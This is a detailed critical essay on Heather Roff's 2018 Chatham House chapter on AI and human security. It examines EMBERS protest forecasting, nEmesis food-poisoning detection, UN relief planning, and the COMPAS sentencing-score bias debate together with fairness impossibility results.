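# Heather Roff on artificial intelligence and human security: the Chatham House chapter of 2018

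## The report, the chapter and the idea of human security

"Advancing Human Security Through Artificial Intelligence" is a ten-page chapter by the political theorist Heather M. Roff. It appeared in June 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, a report by Cummings, Roff and colleagues for Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. The chapter is about human security, an approach that focuses on protecting people, rather than the state, from threats such as violence, hunger, disease and repression. Roff argues that AI can ease or even solve many problems of conflict and development, because it can help people foresee a crisis, plan a response and protect themselves. Her conditions are that the systems should be open source, so that anyone can inspect, change and reuse their code; that their makers should watch for bias; and that someone should be accountable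 for the harm when a system fails.

Roff took her doctorate in 2010 and, according to her curriculum vitae (Roff, 2018), published first on Kant and humanitarian intervention and then on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Her work on these weapons led to her interest in AI software. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she recalled growing fascinated with how AI systems work and being "appalled at the lack of rigor" in how their builders source data.

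### From the 2017 draft to the 2018 report

Chatham House first released the text in May 2017 as a research paper, Roff's *Advancing Human Security through Artificial Intelligence* (2017), with a note that it was a draft for a report due that autumn. The report came out in June 2018 with the text almost unchanged. The main correction was to the source of the seven dimensions of human security, which Roff had credited to the UN's Human Development Report of 2000 instead of the 1994 edition. She also added North Africa to the regions that she expects climate change to hit hardest. The examples of AI did not change, and the newest dated source on AI among them is from 2016.

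One deletion matters more than the corrections. In the summary of the 2017 paper, Roff wrote that AI is "as likely to disempower people as it is to empower them". The 2018 report has its own executive summary, so it omits hers, including that sentence. In both versions she remarks that AI could disempower people "in the most concerning of cases", but this describes a worst case rather than even odds. A reader of the 2018 text alone would therefore think Roff more optimistic than she had been a year earlier.

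In both versions Roff thanks the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies), the government of Canada and Google DeepMind for sponsoring her research. The 2018 version calls the institute the "Future of Life Foundation", apparently by mistake. Roff's curriculum vitae lists a grant from each sponsor, none of them for work on human security as such. The institute gave $136,918 and Canada's defence ministry $25,000, both for work on lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep substantive control over the use of force. DeepMind gave $200,000 for a project on a "practically wise" artificial general intelligence.

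Roff's tie to DeepMind was closer than the acknowledgement suggests. She worked on the company's ethics team in 2017–18, but the biographical note in the 2018 report still places her at Oxford and doesn't mention the DeepMind job. Her footnotes also cite two DeepMind projects favourably, a text-reading system and a panel of outside reviewers for its health work. Her argument doesn't depend on either project, but the report should have disclosed her job at the company.

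### The chapter's place in the report

Hannah Bryce and Jacob Parakilas of Chatham House wrote the introduction and conclusion to the 2018 report, which looks 10 to 15 years ahead, so to about 2028–2033. They sort the uses of AI in international affairs into three roles:

- **Analytical:** combing through data, for instance from the sensors that verify an arms control treaty.
- **Predictive:** estimating what will happen, for instance what position the other side will take in a negotiation.
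- **Operational:** acting in the physical world, as driverless lorries and autonomous weapons do.

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argues in her chapter that truly autonomous weapons are still some way off and that expertise is moving from the defence industry to commercial firms. Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* expects AI to create much wealth without spreading it more evenly.

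Most of what Roff discusses is analytical or predictive. The planning algorithms she describes fit the scheme less well. They search for a good sequence or allocation of actions, such as routes and deliveries, under limits of time and supply. They go beyond forecasting by recommending what to do, but they don't carry out the actions.

### Human security and its critics

The idea reached a wide public through the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Gasper (2020) recounts that Mahbub ul Haq launched the programme's Human Development Report Office in 1989–90 to put people at the centre of development debates, and in 1994 set out to do the same for security. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) equates security "with people rather than territories, with development rather than arms". The timing owed much to the end of the Cold War. The United Nations' *New dimensions of human security*,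 the report's chapter on the subject, called for a transition "from nuclear security to human security". Roff gives a similar history, in which external threats to states had declined, violence inside states had increased, and the old way of thinking had little to offer on internal violence.

The 1994 report divides human security into seven dimensions. The examples below come from Roff's table, except those for community and political security, which follow *Human Security*, a summary by the Global Development Research Center.

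| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Economic | Not living in poverty |
| Food | Being able to get enough to eat |
| Health | Treatment for the sick and defences against disease |
| Environmental | Limits on pollution |
| Personal | Safety from torture, criminal attack or traffic accidents |
| Community | Protection of an indigenous people and its culture |
| Political | A free press and no political detention |

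Human security can also be divided into two parts, freedom from fear and freedom from want. Corrigan (2024), in *AI For Human Security*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, traces this division to Franklin Roosevelt's "Four Freedoms" speech. Freedom from fear is safety from violence and from abuses of fundamental rights, and freedom from want is having one's basic needs met. Each depends on the other, since a family that has fled a war has usually lost its income too.

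Roff reports two objections to the concept. The better known comes from the political scientist Roland Paris, who complained in 2001 that it is "difficult to determine what, if anything, might be excluded". The entry for personal security, for example, covers both torture and traffic accidents. Adopting human security as a goal therefore gives a minister no guidance on which threat to tackle first. *What is human security?*, a briefing on the concept, acknowledges that the broad version is useful for advocacy but has rarely guided research. It adds that policymakers like the broad version because it links development, security and the protection of civilians.

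Narrowing the concept also has a drawback. According to *Need for a gender-sensitive human security framework*, a study of sexual violence in one district of Cameroon, King and Murray proposed limiting the concept to five indicators: poverty, health, education, political freedom and democracy. Paris himself warned that such short lists leave out serious threats to people's safety. King and Murray's list, for example, has no separate indicator for sexual violence.

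The second objection, which Roff takes from a 2006 essay by C. Schittecatte, is that states put freedom from fear before freedom from want. They address war and violence before the slower work of feeding, housing and treating people. Roff accepts this and adds that governments neglect places where they have no strategic or economic interest. Corrigan illustrates both objections. She limits her brief to freedom from fear, partly because freedom from want includes more topics than she could cover and partly because others had already written about AI in health, farming and education.

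Roff replies that failures in practice may be due more to the inability of the UN, governments and civil society to monitor, predict and react to a crisis than to the vagueness of the concept. Many organisations are involved, with different priorities and knowledge. They share too little information and sometimes compete for the same money.

This answers Paris only in part. Roff is surely right that nobody needs a definition of human security to recognise a famine or a massacre, and that people die when warnings come late, however the term is defined. But Paris was asking how to set priorities, and better software does not remove that question. Someone still has to decide which events a forecasting system should forecast, and tell a planning algorithm what makes one plan better than another, and so whether a food shortage in one district outranks an outbreak of disease in the next. Roff comes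 close to conceding this later in the chapter, where she observes that if all human rights have equal value, trade-offs between them are hard to resolve. In a footnote she compares human security to a secular paradise, free of every fear and need, which is more or less what Paris was complaining about.

Her reply answers Schittecatte's objection less well. If governments ignore hunger in places that do not interest them, they would ignore earlier warnings of it too.

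### How the UN has used the idea since

The General Assembly took up the concept in resolution 66/290 of 2012, which Roff quotes. It calls for "people-centred, comprehensive, context-specific and prevention-oriented" responses that better protect everyone and make them more able to act for themselves. That wording suits her case well, since the purpose of forecasting is prevention. *Digitalization of health care in low- and middle-income countries* notes that the UN has since tied human security to the Sustainable Development Goals, its development targets for 2030, and itself extends the term to cover the protection of patients' data.

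UNDP returned to the subject in a special report in 2022. *Kecerdasan Buatan dan Keamanan Manusia* (Al-Husin, 2025), an Indonesian article on AI and human security, reports that UNDP now works with three freedoms (from fear, from want and from indignity) and counts digital technology among the new threats to human security. This is a change of emphasis from Roff's chapter, which presents AI chiefly as a remedy with some dangerous side effects, and is closer to the sentence dropped from her 2017 summary.

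Al-Husin applies the 2022 framework to defence and policing, and concludes that autonomous weapons and face recognition create new conflicts between and within states. Some of the evidence is poor. Al-Husin attributes civilian deaths from US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2009 and 2015 to AI targeting errors, although people flew those drones and chose when to fire.

### The three constraints

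Roff places the blame on the response to threats rather than on the concept of human security. She attributes failed responses to three constraints: people cannot know about threats in advance, cannot plan suitable responses, and lack the capacity to act effectively when the time comes. The rest of the chapter depends on these constraints.

Roff discusses each constraint in its own part of the chapter. "Knowledge" covers EMBERS, a system that forecasts events such as civil unrest from public data; medical diagnosis by mobile phone; and a tool that mines social media to point health inspectors towards likely sources of food poisoning. "Planning" covers relief logistics and the slow deployment of UN peacekeepers. "Empowerment" is about giving people and organisations the means to make better decisions about their own safety. A final part sets out the safeguards.

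Roff cautions that AI "is not a panacea". She writes that it is very good at finding patterns in large amounts of data and classifying things quickly, but that it cannot yet reason as humans do and is no substitute for general intelligence with common sense. (This description was fair in 2017 but has dated badly.) A few lines later, though, she says it is reasonable to expect AI to overcome all three constraints "in the coming years".

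Her reasons do not support a claim that broad. She argues that AI is strong at pattern recognition and planning, which bears on the first two constraints. The third is a shortage of means and power, which pattern recognition cannot directly supply. The part on empowerment gives few examples of AI empowering anybody and several of it doing harm, including a biased score that courts used in sentencing. The case for AI is therefore strongest on foresight and plausible on planning, but on capacity it is mostly hope.

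### What the editors made of it

In the executive summary of Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), also published on the report's web page, the editors credit Roff with a distinction between data and knowledge. They say that machines are good at sorting data, while humans "remain far better" at knowledge. Roff does distinguish the two. She writes that data are discrete facts without meaning, which become information once people give them meaning, and that information feeds knowledge. But she never ranks humans above machines at knowledge, and her statement that AI can help extract "content and meaning" from many sources weighs against that ranking.

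The ranking seems closer to Cummings's chapter in the same report, where a diagram places computers at the routine-skills end and humans at the knowledge-and-expertise end. The editors may have conflated the two chapters.

The six recommendations take up only some of Roff's proposals. One is that companies, foundations and governments should pay for AI with humanitarian goals on a not-for-profit basis, because private firms are unlikely to profit from it soon. The editors mention planning algorithms and faster emergency response here. Another is that AI expertise should spread beyond a few countries and a narrow part of the population, partly to reduce bias. A third, on codes of practice, also has a counterpart in her text. The other three concern public understanding of AI, relations between public and private developers (especially in defence) and the design of interfaces between people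 and machines.

The list omits open source, the main policy demand of Roff's chapter. The executive summary attributes to her a call for "equality of access to technology", which a government could satisfy by buying licences. Her demand for rules on refugees' data is also missing, though in their introduction Bryce and Parakilas ask for strict protection of personal data. *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs* (Cummings and Roff, 2018), a short explainer that Chatham House published on the same day, covers the same six points and also omits open source, although Roff is a named author.

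Few citations of the chapter can be traced, and the works closest to it in subject do not cite it. ICT4Peace's *Digital Human Security 2020*, a Swiss foundation's paper on human security and AI, came out in December 2018, six months after the report, and mentions neither Roff nor Chatham House. Corrigan covers much of the same ground, including crisis forecasting, biased scores in the courts and technology for refugees, but does not include Roff in a long bibliography. Al-Husin does cite Roff, but for a 2019 text. Roff's own curriculum vitae lists the chapter under a different volume, *Emerging Technologies and Human Security*, dated 2017, which may have been a working title for the report.

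## Forecasting crises and planning relief

Roff's main evidence that AI can help people foresee crises is the forecasting system EMBERS (Early Model-Based Event Recognition using Surrogates). In her chapter of the report by Cummings and colleagues, she writes that it forecasts key events up to eight days ahead with 94 per cent accuracy, and that this "far outstrips" what traditional political science can do to predict and explain war. Both numbers are based on the project's results, but those results concern protests, not wars. The eight days is an average rather than a maximum, and the 94 per cent is not an accuracy rate.

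### How EMBERS turned public data into warnings

A team led by Virginia Tech built EMBERS for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. From November 2012, the system emailed about 40 forecasts a day to outside evaluators as it made them. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes the part of the system that forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. Other parts forecast elections and disease outbreaks.

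The software collected tweets, news, blogs and economic data. It identified the language of each text, turned words such as "tomorrow" into dates and worked out which city the text was about. Five models then produced forecasts from the results:

- The planned-protest model searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It used a tweet only if people had retweeted it at least 20 times.
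- The volume model was a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability. Its inputs included daily counts of protest words, exchange rates and use of the anonymity network Tor.
- The query-expansion model began with a few words such as "protest", collected tweets containing them, added other words typical of those tweets, and repeated the search. In 2014 it picked up Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper.
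- The cascade model measured how a topic spread from Twitter users to their followers.
- The baseline model used no news at all and projected the recent pattern of protests forward.

A final program merged duplicate warnings and dropped the weaker ones. Each remaining warning gave a date, a city, a reason for the protest, the group likely to take part and a probability.

### What the 94 per cent measures

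To score the warnings, analysts at MITRE, a non-profit contractor, read newspapers and listed the protests that had taken place. The scorers then paired warnings with protests if the two were in the same country and no more than seven days apart, and if the warning came before the newspaper report. A stricter version also required the two places to be within 300 km of each other. Each pair earned up to one point for each of date, location, type of event and population, so the maximum was 4. The date score, for instance, was 1 − min(*d*, 7)/7, where *d* is the number of days between the forecast date and the real one.

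If EMBERS forecast a peaceful protest about wages by teachers, and doctors held a violent one about wages in the same city two days after the forecast date, the warning would still count as a match. It would score 5/7 for the date, 1 for the location, 2/3 for the type and nothing for the population, or about 2.4 in all.

Precision is the share of warnings that matched a protest, and recall is the share of protests that had a warning. In *EMBERS at 4 years*, Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016) report both figures for three points in the project. The first row below comes from the 2014 paper.

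| Results | Precision | Recall | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 paper, ten countries | 0.69 | 0.82 | 8.88 days |
| Month 12 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 3.89 days |
| Month 24 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 7.54 days |
| Month 36 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 9.76 days |

Roff's 94 per cent is almost certainly the project's precision at month 24. The project's flyer, Virginia Tech's *EMBERS*, gives the same figure (0.94) and explains precision as "How many warnings matched an event?" So 94 per cent of the warnings matched a protest. About a third of protests had no warning.

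The team could also change this number by having EMBERS send out only its safest warnings, which raised precision and usually lowered recall. The programme began in April 2012, according to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*, so month 24 was probably in spring 2014, within weeks of the paper that reported 0.69. The month 36 results, which were public a year before Roff's first draft came out, show a better balance between precision and recall.

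Lead time runs from the warning to the newspaper report of the protest, not to the protest itself, so a warning sent on the day of a protest could still "beat the news".

Even so, EMBERS was a serious system that made real forecasts, which outsiders scored. In 2013 it produced almost twice as many perfect warnings as a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the previous three months.

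### Why one accuracy figure says little about rare events

For rare events, "94 per cent accuracy" would be less impressive than it sounds, even if it meant, as most readers will assume, that a system is right 94 times out of 100.

In an invented example, a forecasting system covers 1,000 district-weeks (each is one district watched for one week), and unrest occurs in 20 of them. The system is right 94 per cent of the time, both for weeks with unrest and for quiet weeks. It flags 0.94 × 20, or about 19, of the weeks with unrest. It also flags 0.06 × 980, or about 59, of the quiet weeks. These false positives make up three-quarters of the alarms. A system that never raised an alarm would be right 98 per cent of the time but useless, because it would miss all the unrest.

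Over the same 1,000 weeks, a system with the precision and recall of EMBERS at month 24 would forecast 13 of the 20 outbreaks of unrest and raise about one false alarm. Both systems could be described as "94 per cent", but an aid agency would use them very differently.

How often the event occurs matters as much as the quality of the system. If 200 of the 1,000 weeks had unrest, the first system would raise 188 true alarms and only 48 false ones. EMBERS had this advantage because the ten countries it covered had hundreds of protests a month.

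### Protests are easier to forecast than wars

Organisers usually want people to know about a protest. Where unrest is lawful, more than 75 per cent of protests are planned, organised or announced in advance, according to *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016). During the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013, about 68 per cent of EMBERS's alerts came from its planned-protest model. A rise in bus fares had set off the protests. The system missed their start but followed their growth well.

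Armies rarely use Facebook to announce their attacks. Wars also begin far less often than protests, so there are fewer cases to learn from and false alarms are a bigger problem. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues on the EMBERS team acknowledged such limits, giving the rise of Islamic State as an example of an event that a model might not be able to forecast at the start, although it might track the event's momentum afterwards. Roff's comparison with political science is therefore uneven, because it sets success in forecasting protests against difficulty in forecasting wars, which is a harder task.

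She also contrasts EMBERS with scholars who "trudge through" texts and code them by hand, but EMBERS depended on hand coding too. MITRE's analysts produced the list of protests that the team used to train and score the models, and in 2016 the team called this work the most labour-intensive part of the project.

Another problem is that a protest is not necessarily a threat to human security. Muthiah and colleagues point out that protests show governments what citizens care about, and they accept that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse the forecasts. They argue that societies need accountable institutions rather than a ban on the science, and that a dictator who knows what people really think may be more willing to negotiate. They may be right, but a police chief could also use a warning that names the city, the date and the group to stop a march. Political freedom is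 one of the seven dimensions of human security, and Roff doesn't discuss this risk when she recommends EMBERS.

### Roff's second look at EMBERS

Two years after the Chatham House report, Roff (2020) returned to the system in *Uncomfortable Ground Truths*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Roff gives no accuracy rate for the system and says only that in many cases it predicted "a high percentage" of civil unrest events. Most of the essay is about possible flaws in the system.

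One of the things Roff criticizes is ANEW, a word list that EMBERS used to score the emotion in a text. Its makers had asked introductory psychology students at the University of Florida to rate English words on nine-point scales. The EMBERS team translated the list into Spanish and Portuguese. Roff notes that its religious words were all Christian, and that it had twelve words relating to women, including "whore", but only five relating to men. A companion article from Brookings, *Forecasting and predictive analytics*, calls the reliance on ANEW a "house of cards".

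That claim is too strong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not list ANEW scores among the inputs to their five models, so it is unclear how much the word list affected the forecasts. Roff herself says the rest of the system may make up for the weakness.

Her second, more damaging criticism concerns a 2016 proposal by two members of the team to use software to extend MITRE's hand-made list, which covered only the original project. Forecasts by one fallible program would then be checked against the output of another. Roff cites a study of GDELT, a different automated event database, in which even the most accurate category, protests, was right only 35.3 per cent of the time. The new software did much better in a three-month test, but she argues that it was still prone to duplicates and false positives and could not serve as a gold standard.

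She still sees "great utility" in such tools if their makers are open about data, assumptions and limits. The essay also quotes an unnamed expert who said that modellers "throw them over the wall" and don't learn what happens to their forecasts. The 2018 chapter has little on this gap between a warning and a decision.

According to the project page that Roff cited, now Virginia Tech's *Network Science*, EMBERS ran from 2012 to 2016 and received more than $22 million in funding. Members of the team have since applied the approach to mass migration, cyberattacks and traffic incidents, according to Virginia Tech's *EMBERS project recognized with Test of Time Award* (2025). A leading data-mining conference gave the award for the 2014 paper.

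### Conflict forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who forecast war have moved towards stating their uncertainty openly. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest run by VIEWS, a forecasting project with researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Teams had to forecast the number of battle deaths in each country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. One of the entries, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), explains that teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024 and the organisers locked them until the real figures came in.

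Entrants in an earlier VIEWS contest had to forecast the change in deaths, while those in the new one had to give a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The range is more useful for relief work because an agency that expects 50 deaths, and almost certainly fewer than 100, can plan differently from one that expects 50 but sees a real chance of 2,000.

Roff expected that software would soon understand text instead of counting words, and that this would improve systems like EMBERS. Language models can now read text, but the forecasts haven't always improved. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, whether conflicts in 22 countries would escalate. In the countries that the English-language press covered least, Llama predicted escalation every time. In the most-covered countries, GPT-4o predicted no escalations, but five occurred.

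A logistic regression with eleven inputs, none of which identified the country, beat both language models, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.402. The language models were old by 2026, so the result doesn't show what the best current ones can do. It does suggest that such errors may fall in neglected places, where early warning matters most for human security. The most heavily covered conflict zone had 224 times as much coverage as the least covered.

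Other researchers give the models more information. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compares forecasts from a model's memory with forecasts that also draw on recent news and conflict data. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), the models receive conflict statistics and the scores from two conventional forecasting programs, then predict whether deaths over the next two weeks will be more than 30 per cent above the recent level. Deaths rose that much in 21 per cent of the 310 main test cases, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 79 per cent of the time.

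### Tweets and restaurant inspections

Roff's main health example is nEmesis, which searched tweets for signs of food poisoning so that health inspectors in Las Vegas could go first to the restaurants most likely to be unsafe. It is more modest than EMBERS, but the evidence for it is in some ways better.

Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deploying nEmesis* how the software linked anyone who tweeted from within 50 metres of a food business to the nearest such business, then collected their tweets for the next five days. A language model trained on 8,000 labelled tweets scored each tweet for signs of illness, with "stomachache" raising the score and "sick of being" lowering it. The software then ranked restaurants by the number of customers who seemed to have fallen ill. On a typical day it linked about 600 people to a food business and found only about 12 new tweets that strongly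 suggested food poisoning.

The trial began in January 2015 and ran for three months. Inspectors visited 142 businesses, half of them flagged by nEmesis and half chosen as controls with a similar location, size, cuisine and permit. The inspectors didn't know which were which. They gave the flagged businesses nine demerits on average and the controls six, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). They found serious health hazards at 11 flagged businesses and 7 controls.

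In their headline claim, Sadilek and colleagues call 11 businesses against 7 a 64 per cent improvement, but it is 57 per cent. They seem to have divided 7 by 11. *Deploying nEmesis* (Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues, 2016), the version Roff cites, gives 63 per cent. The difference of four businesses could also easily be due to chance.

They then estimate that nEmesis could prevent more than 9,000 cases of illness a year in Las Vegas. This assumes that each of the four extra businesses would otherwise have caused an average outbreak of 17.8 illnesses. If every business with a serious hazard were about to cause an outbreak, the control group's rate would imply around 1,600 outbreaks among the district's nearly 16,000 food businesses. The district usually investigated about seven suspected cases in those three months. Many cases of food poisoning go unreported, but underreporting is very unlikely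 to explain so large a difference.

Later work supports the basic idea. Sadilek, Caty and colleagues (2018), in *Machine-learned epidemiology*, used Google searches and location data to flag possibly unsafe restaurants in Las Vegas and Chicago. Inspectors judged 52.3 per cent of 132 flagged restaurants unsafe, compared with 24.7 per cent of the restaurants they inspected for other reasons. In Chicago the system was also better than customers' complaints at identifying unsafe restaurants, perhaps because people tend to blame the last place they ate. In 38 per cent of the cases the system linked to a restaurant, the likely source was an earlier meal.

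But such tools are not yet standard everywhere. The UK Health Security Agency tested language models on restaurant reviews and reported in *AI could help detect and investigate foodborne illness outbreaks* (2025) that the method needed further work before routine use. Access to real-time data was a particular obstacle.

The restaurant systems succeed under conditions that are rare in war zones. Las Vegas already had inspectors with the power to close a kitchen, and a false alarm led to only one unnecessary visit. The 2018 system was therefore worth using even though almost half of the restaurants it flagged turned out to be safe.

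### Peacekeepers and relief supplies

Roff's discussion of planning begins with peacekeeping. The UN needs six to 12 months to plan and field a credible mission, which she attributes to a rigid process for setting missions up and repeated budget limits that have frustrated attempts at faster deployment. She sums these up as politicking and lack of money. Yet she later sees "no ostensible reason" why planning AI could not meet the main objectives and automate most of the tasks of the UN's Department of Field Support, which handled logistics, staffing and supplies for missions.

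The algorithms Roff has in mind search for the best way to meet an objective within given constraints. A planner specifies the objective, such as the shortest total delivery time, and the constraints, such as the number of lorries and the stock in each warehouse. Roff writes that these algorithms can be used in disasters to plan where to put supply stations, which routes to take for deliveries and evacuation, and how much relief to send and when. Some programs use a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate plans, combines parts of the best ones, makes random changes and repeats the process.

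The objective given to a planning program can determine who gets help. Imagine ten lorries that each carry 10 tonnes. In a day, a lorry can make two trips to a nearby town that needs 200 tonnes, or one trip to a remote village that needs 100. A program told to deliver as much as possible will send every lorry to the town, which gets all 200 tonnes, while the village gets nothing. A program told to meet the same share of each place's need will send five lorries to each. The town then gets 100 tonnes and the village 50, half of what each needs, but the total falls to 150 tonnes. No algorithm can determine which plan is right, so a planner has to set the priorities before the lorries leave. Roland Paris raised the same problem of priorities about human security.

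Roff's own diagnosis also implies a limit on how much time planning software could save. Suppose a mission takes nine months to field, three of them for planning. Software that halved the planning time would save six weeks, and the mission would still take seven and a half months. Even instant planning would leave six months, the bottom of the range she quotes. Six weeks could save many lives during a massacre, but the software would not get the Security Council to agree sooner or governments to pay for troops and aircraft.

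Roff's best suggestion on relief planning, made in a footnote, is that the UN could draw up detailed plans earlier, while diplomats are still negotiating. It now does this planning after the political decisions, although many emergencies are long-running conflicts about which it already has much of the information it needs. Software would make earlier planning cheaper, but the main change is to the order of the steps, and the UN could make that change without AI.

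The UN replaced the department at the start of 2019 as part of a management reform, and much of its work went to a new Department of Operational Support.

Roff thought that charities and civil society groups might be the best places to try planning tools, since they face fewer political obstacles and bureaucratic rules. She cites research papers on the algorithms but no relief operation that had used one, so she reports no measured gain in speed or cost. Relief agencies do use such tools. The World Food Programme's Optimus software, for example, helps staff choose foods, suppliers and delivery routes together. These methods suit buying and moving food better than setting up a peacekeeping mission, because the agency controls more of the decisions and can measure the cost of each plan.

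## Sentencing scores, refugee biometrics and the safeguards Roff proposed

The systems that Roff discusses later in her chapter deal with individual people, who can end up in jail or in danger because of an error or a leak. Forecasts of unrest and delivery plans deal mostly with districts and lorries. The systems that handle individuals are also Roff's best support for the claim in her 2017 summary that AI is as likely to disempower people as to empower them. She does not count good and bad outcomes, so the claim is better read as a warning than as an estimate.

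Roff reasons that software that finds patterns in data will also find the racism and inequality in them. Within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was posting racist and sexist messages it had picked up from users. Two more important cases are a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and the fingerprints and iris scans that aid agencies take from refugees.

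### What ProPublica found about COMPAS

In her chapter of the report by Cummings and colleagues, Roff writes that an algorithm used to predict reoffending got black defendants' scores wrong "along all metrics", including the risk of violence. She adds that courts considered these scores in sentencing and that people received unfair punishments as a result.

The algorithm is COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Separate scores cover violent reoffending and failure to appear in court.

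Roff's source is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which explains the methods behind the American news organisation's 2016 investigation. Its reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for Broward County, Florida, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They checked who had been arrested again within two years. In the table, "flagged" means a medium or high score.

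| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were thus nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a flag. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, these black defendants were three times as likely to get one. The score for violent reoffending had a similar bias. After allowing for criminal record, age, sex and later reoffending, ProPublica found black defendants 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

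Northpointe replied with the figures in the last row. Roughly six in ten flagged people reoffended whatever their race, so a flag meant about the same for both groups. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who used the product, and that a defendant wrongly labelled a future criminal would see it very differently.

### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

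In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants. Half of group A and 30 per cent of group B will reoffend. The score flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
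| Flagged but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Among people who will not reoffend, the score is more than twice as likely to flag those in group A as those in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people in that group, including more by mistake. Group A also has fewer non-reoffenders, so these mistakes affect a larger share of them.

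If a programmer tried to correct this by cutting group A's false positive rate to 17 per cent while still flagging 300 reoffenders, the score could flag only 86 non-reoffenders in that group. About 78 per cent of flagged people in group A would then reoffend, against 60 per cent in group B, so the score would no longer meet Northpointe's definition of fairness.

Chouldechova gives the general relation:

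False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *PPV* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *FNR* is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged. If two groups have the same *PPV* but different values of *p*, they must differ in at least one of the two error rates.

The formula requires a gap but doesn't fix its size. If COMPAS had flagged 72 per cent of white reoffenders, as it did with black reoffenders, and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants had still reoffended, the white false positive rate would have been about 32 per cent instead of 23. The proof therefore doesn't justify the size of the gap in Broward County.

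Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions. A score of 70 per cent should mean a 70 per cent chance of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. A score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. The result applies however the score is produced, so a judge who estimated risk without a computer would face the same conflict.

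How much the conflict matters depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Suppose a court jails flagged defendants for twelve weeks before trial and releases everyone else immediately. People in group A who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 4.8 weeks in jail, compared with 2.1 weeks for those in group B.

### What survives of Roff's claim

"Along all metrics" is wrong if it means every measure of accuracy, since flagged black defendants reoffended slightly more often than flagged white ones. Roff may have meant that the bias appeared in every COMPAS score. ProPublica found this bias in both scores it analysed, but it didn't analyse the third, which predicts failure to appear.

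Her statement about sentencing also goes beyond the data. Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and ProPublica discarded scores from other stages. Courts elsewhere did use such scores in sentencing, but the Broward figures can't show how the scores affected those sentences.

The main finding holds up. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how the reporters built their dataset, which left too many reoffenders in it. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. The correction also makes COMPAS look worse in one respect, because the lower reoffending rate means that only about 52 per cent of flagged people reoffended, rather than the 61 per cent that ProPublica reported.

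Roff also briefly mentions gender bias, for which the evidence is in one respect stronger than for racial bias. Among people whom COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2 per cent of the men reoffended but only 47.5 per cent of the women. The same rating implied a different likelihood of reoffending for men and women, so the score failed the standard that Northpointe used to defend it against claims of racial bias. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

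The data also count any new arrest as reoffending, a problem that supports Roff's general point about inequality. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will reproduce it.

### Bias as bad social science

Roff returned to the subject in May 2024 with a post on her Substack newsletter, *Is it "AI" Bias or is it just "Bias" and Bad Social Science?* The post examines REACH VET, a tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to prevent suicide. Its title shifts the question from the software to the people who design the research behind it. Roff had already written in 2018 that bias may come from the available data or from society, so the shift is smaller than it seems.

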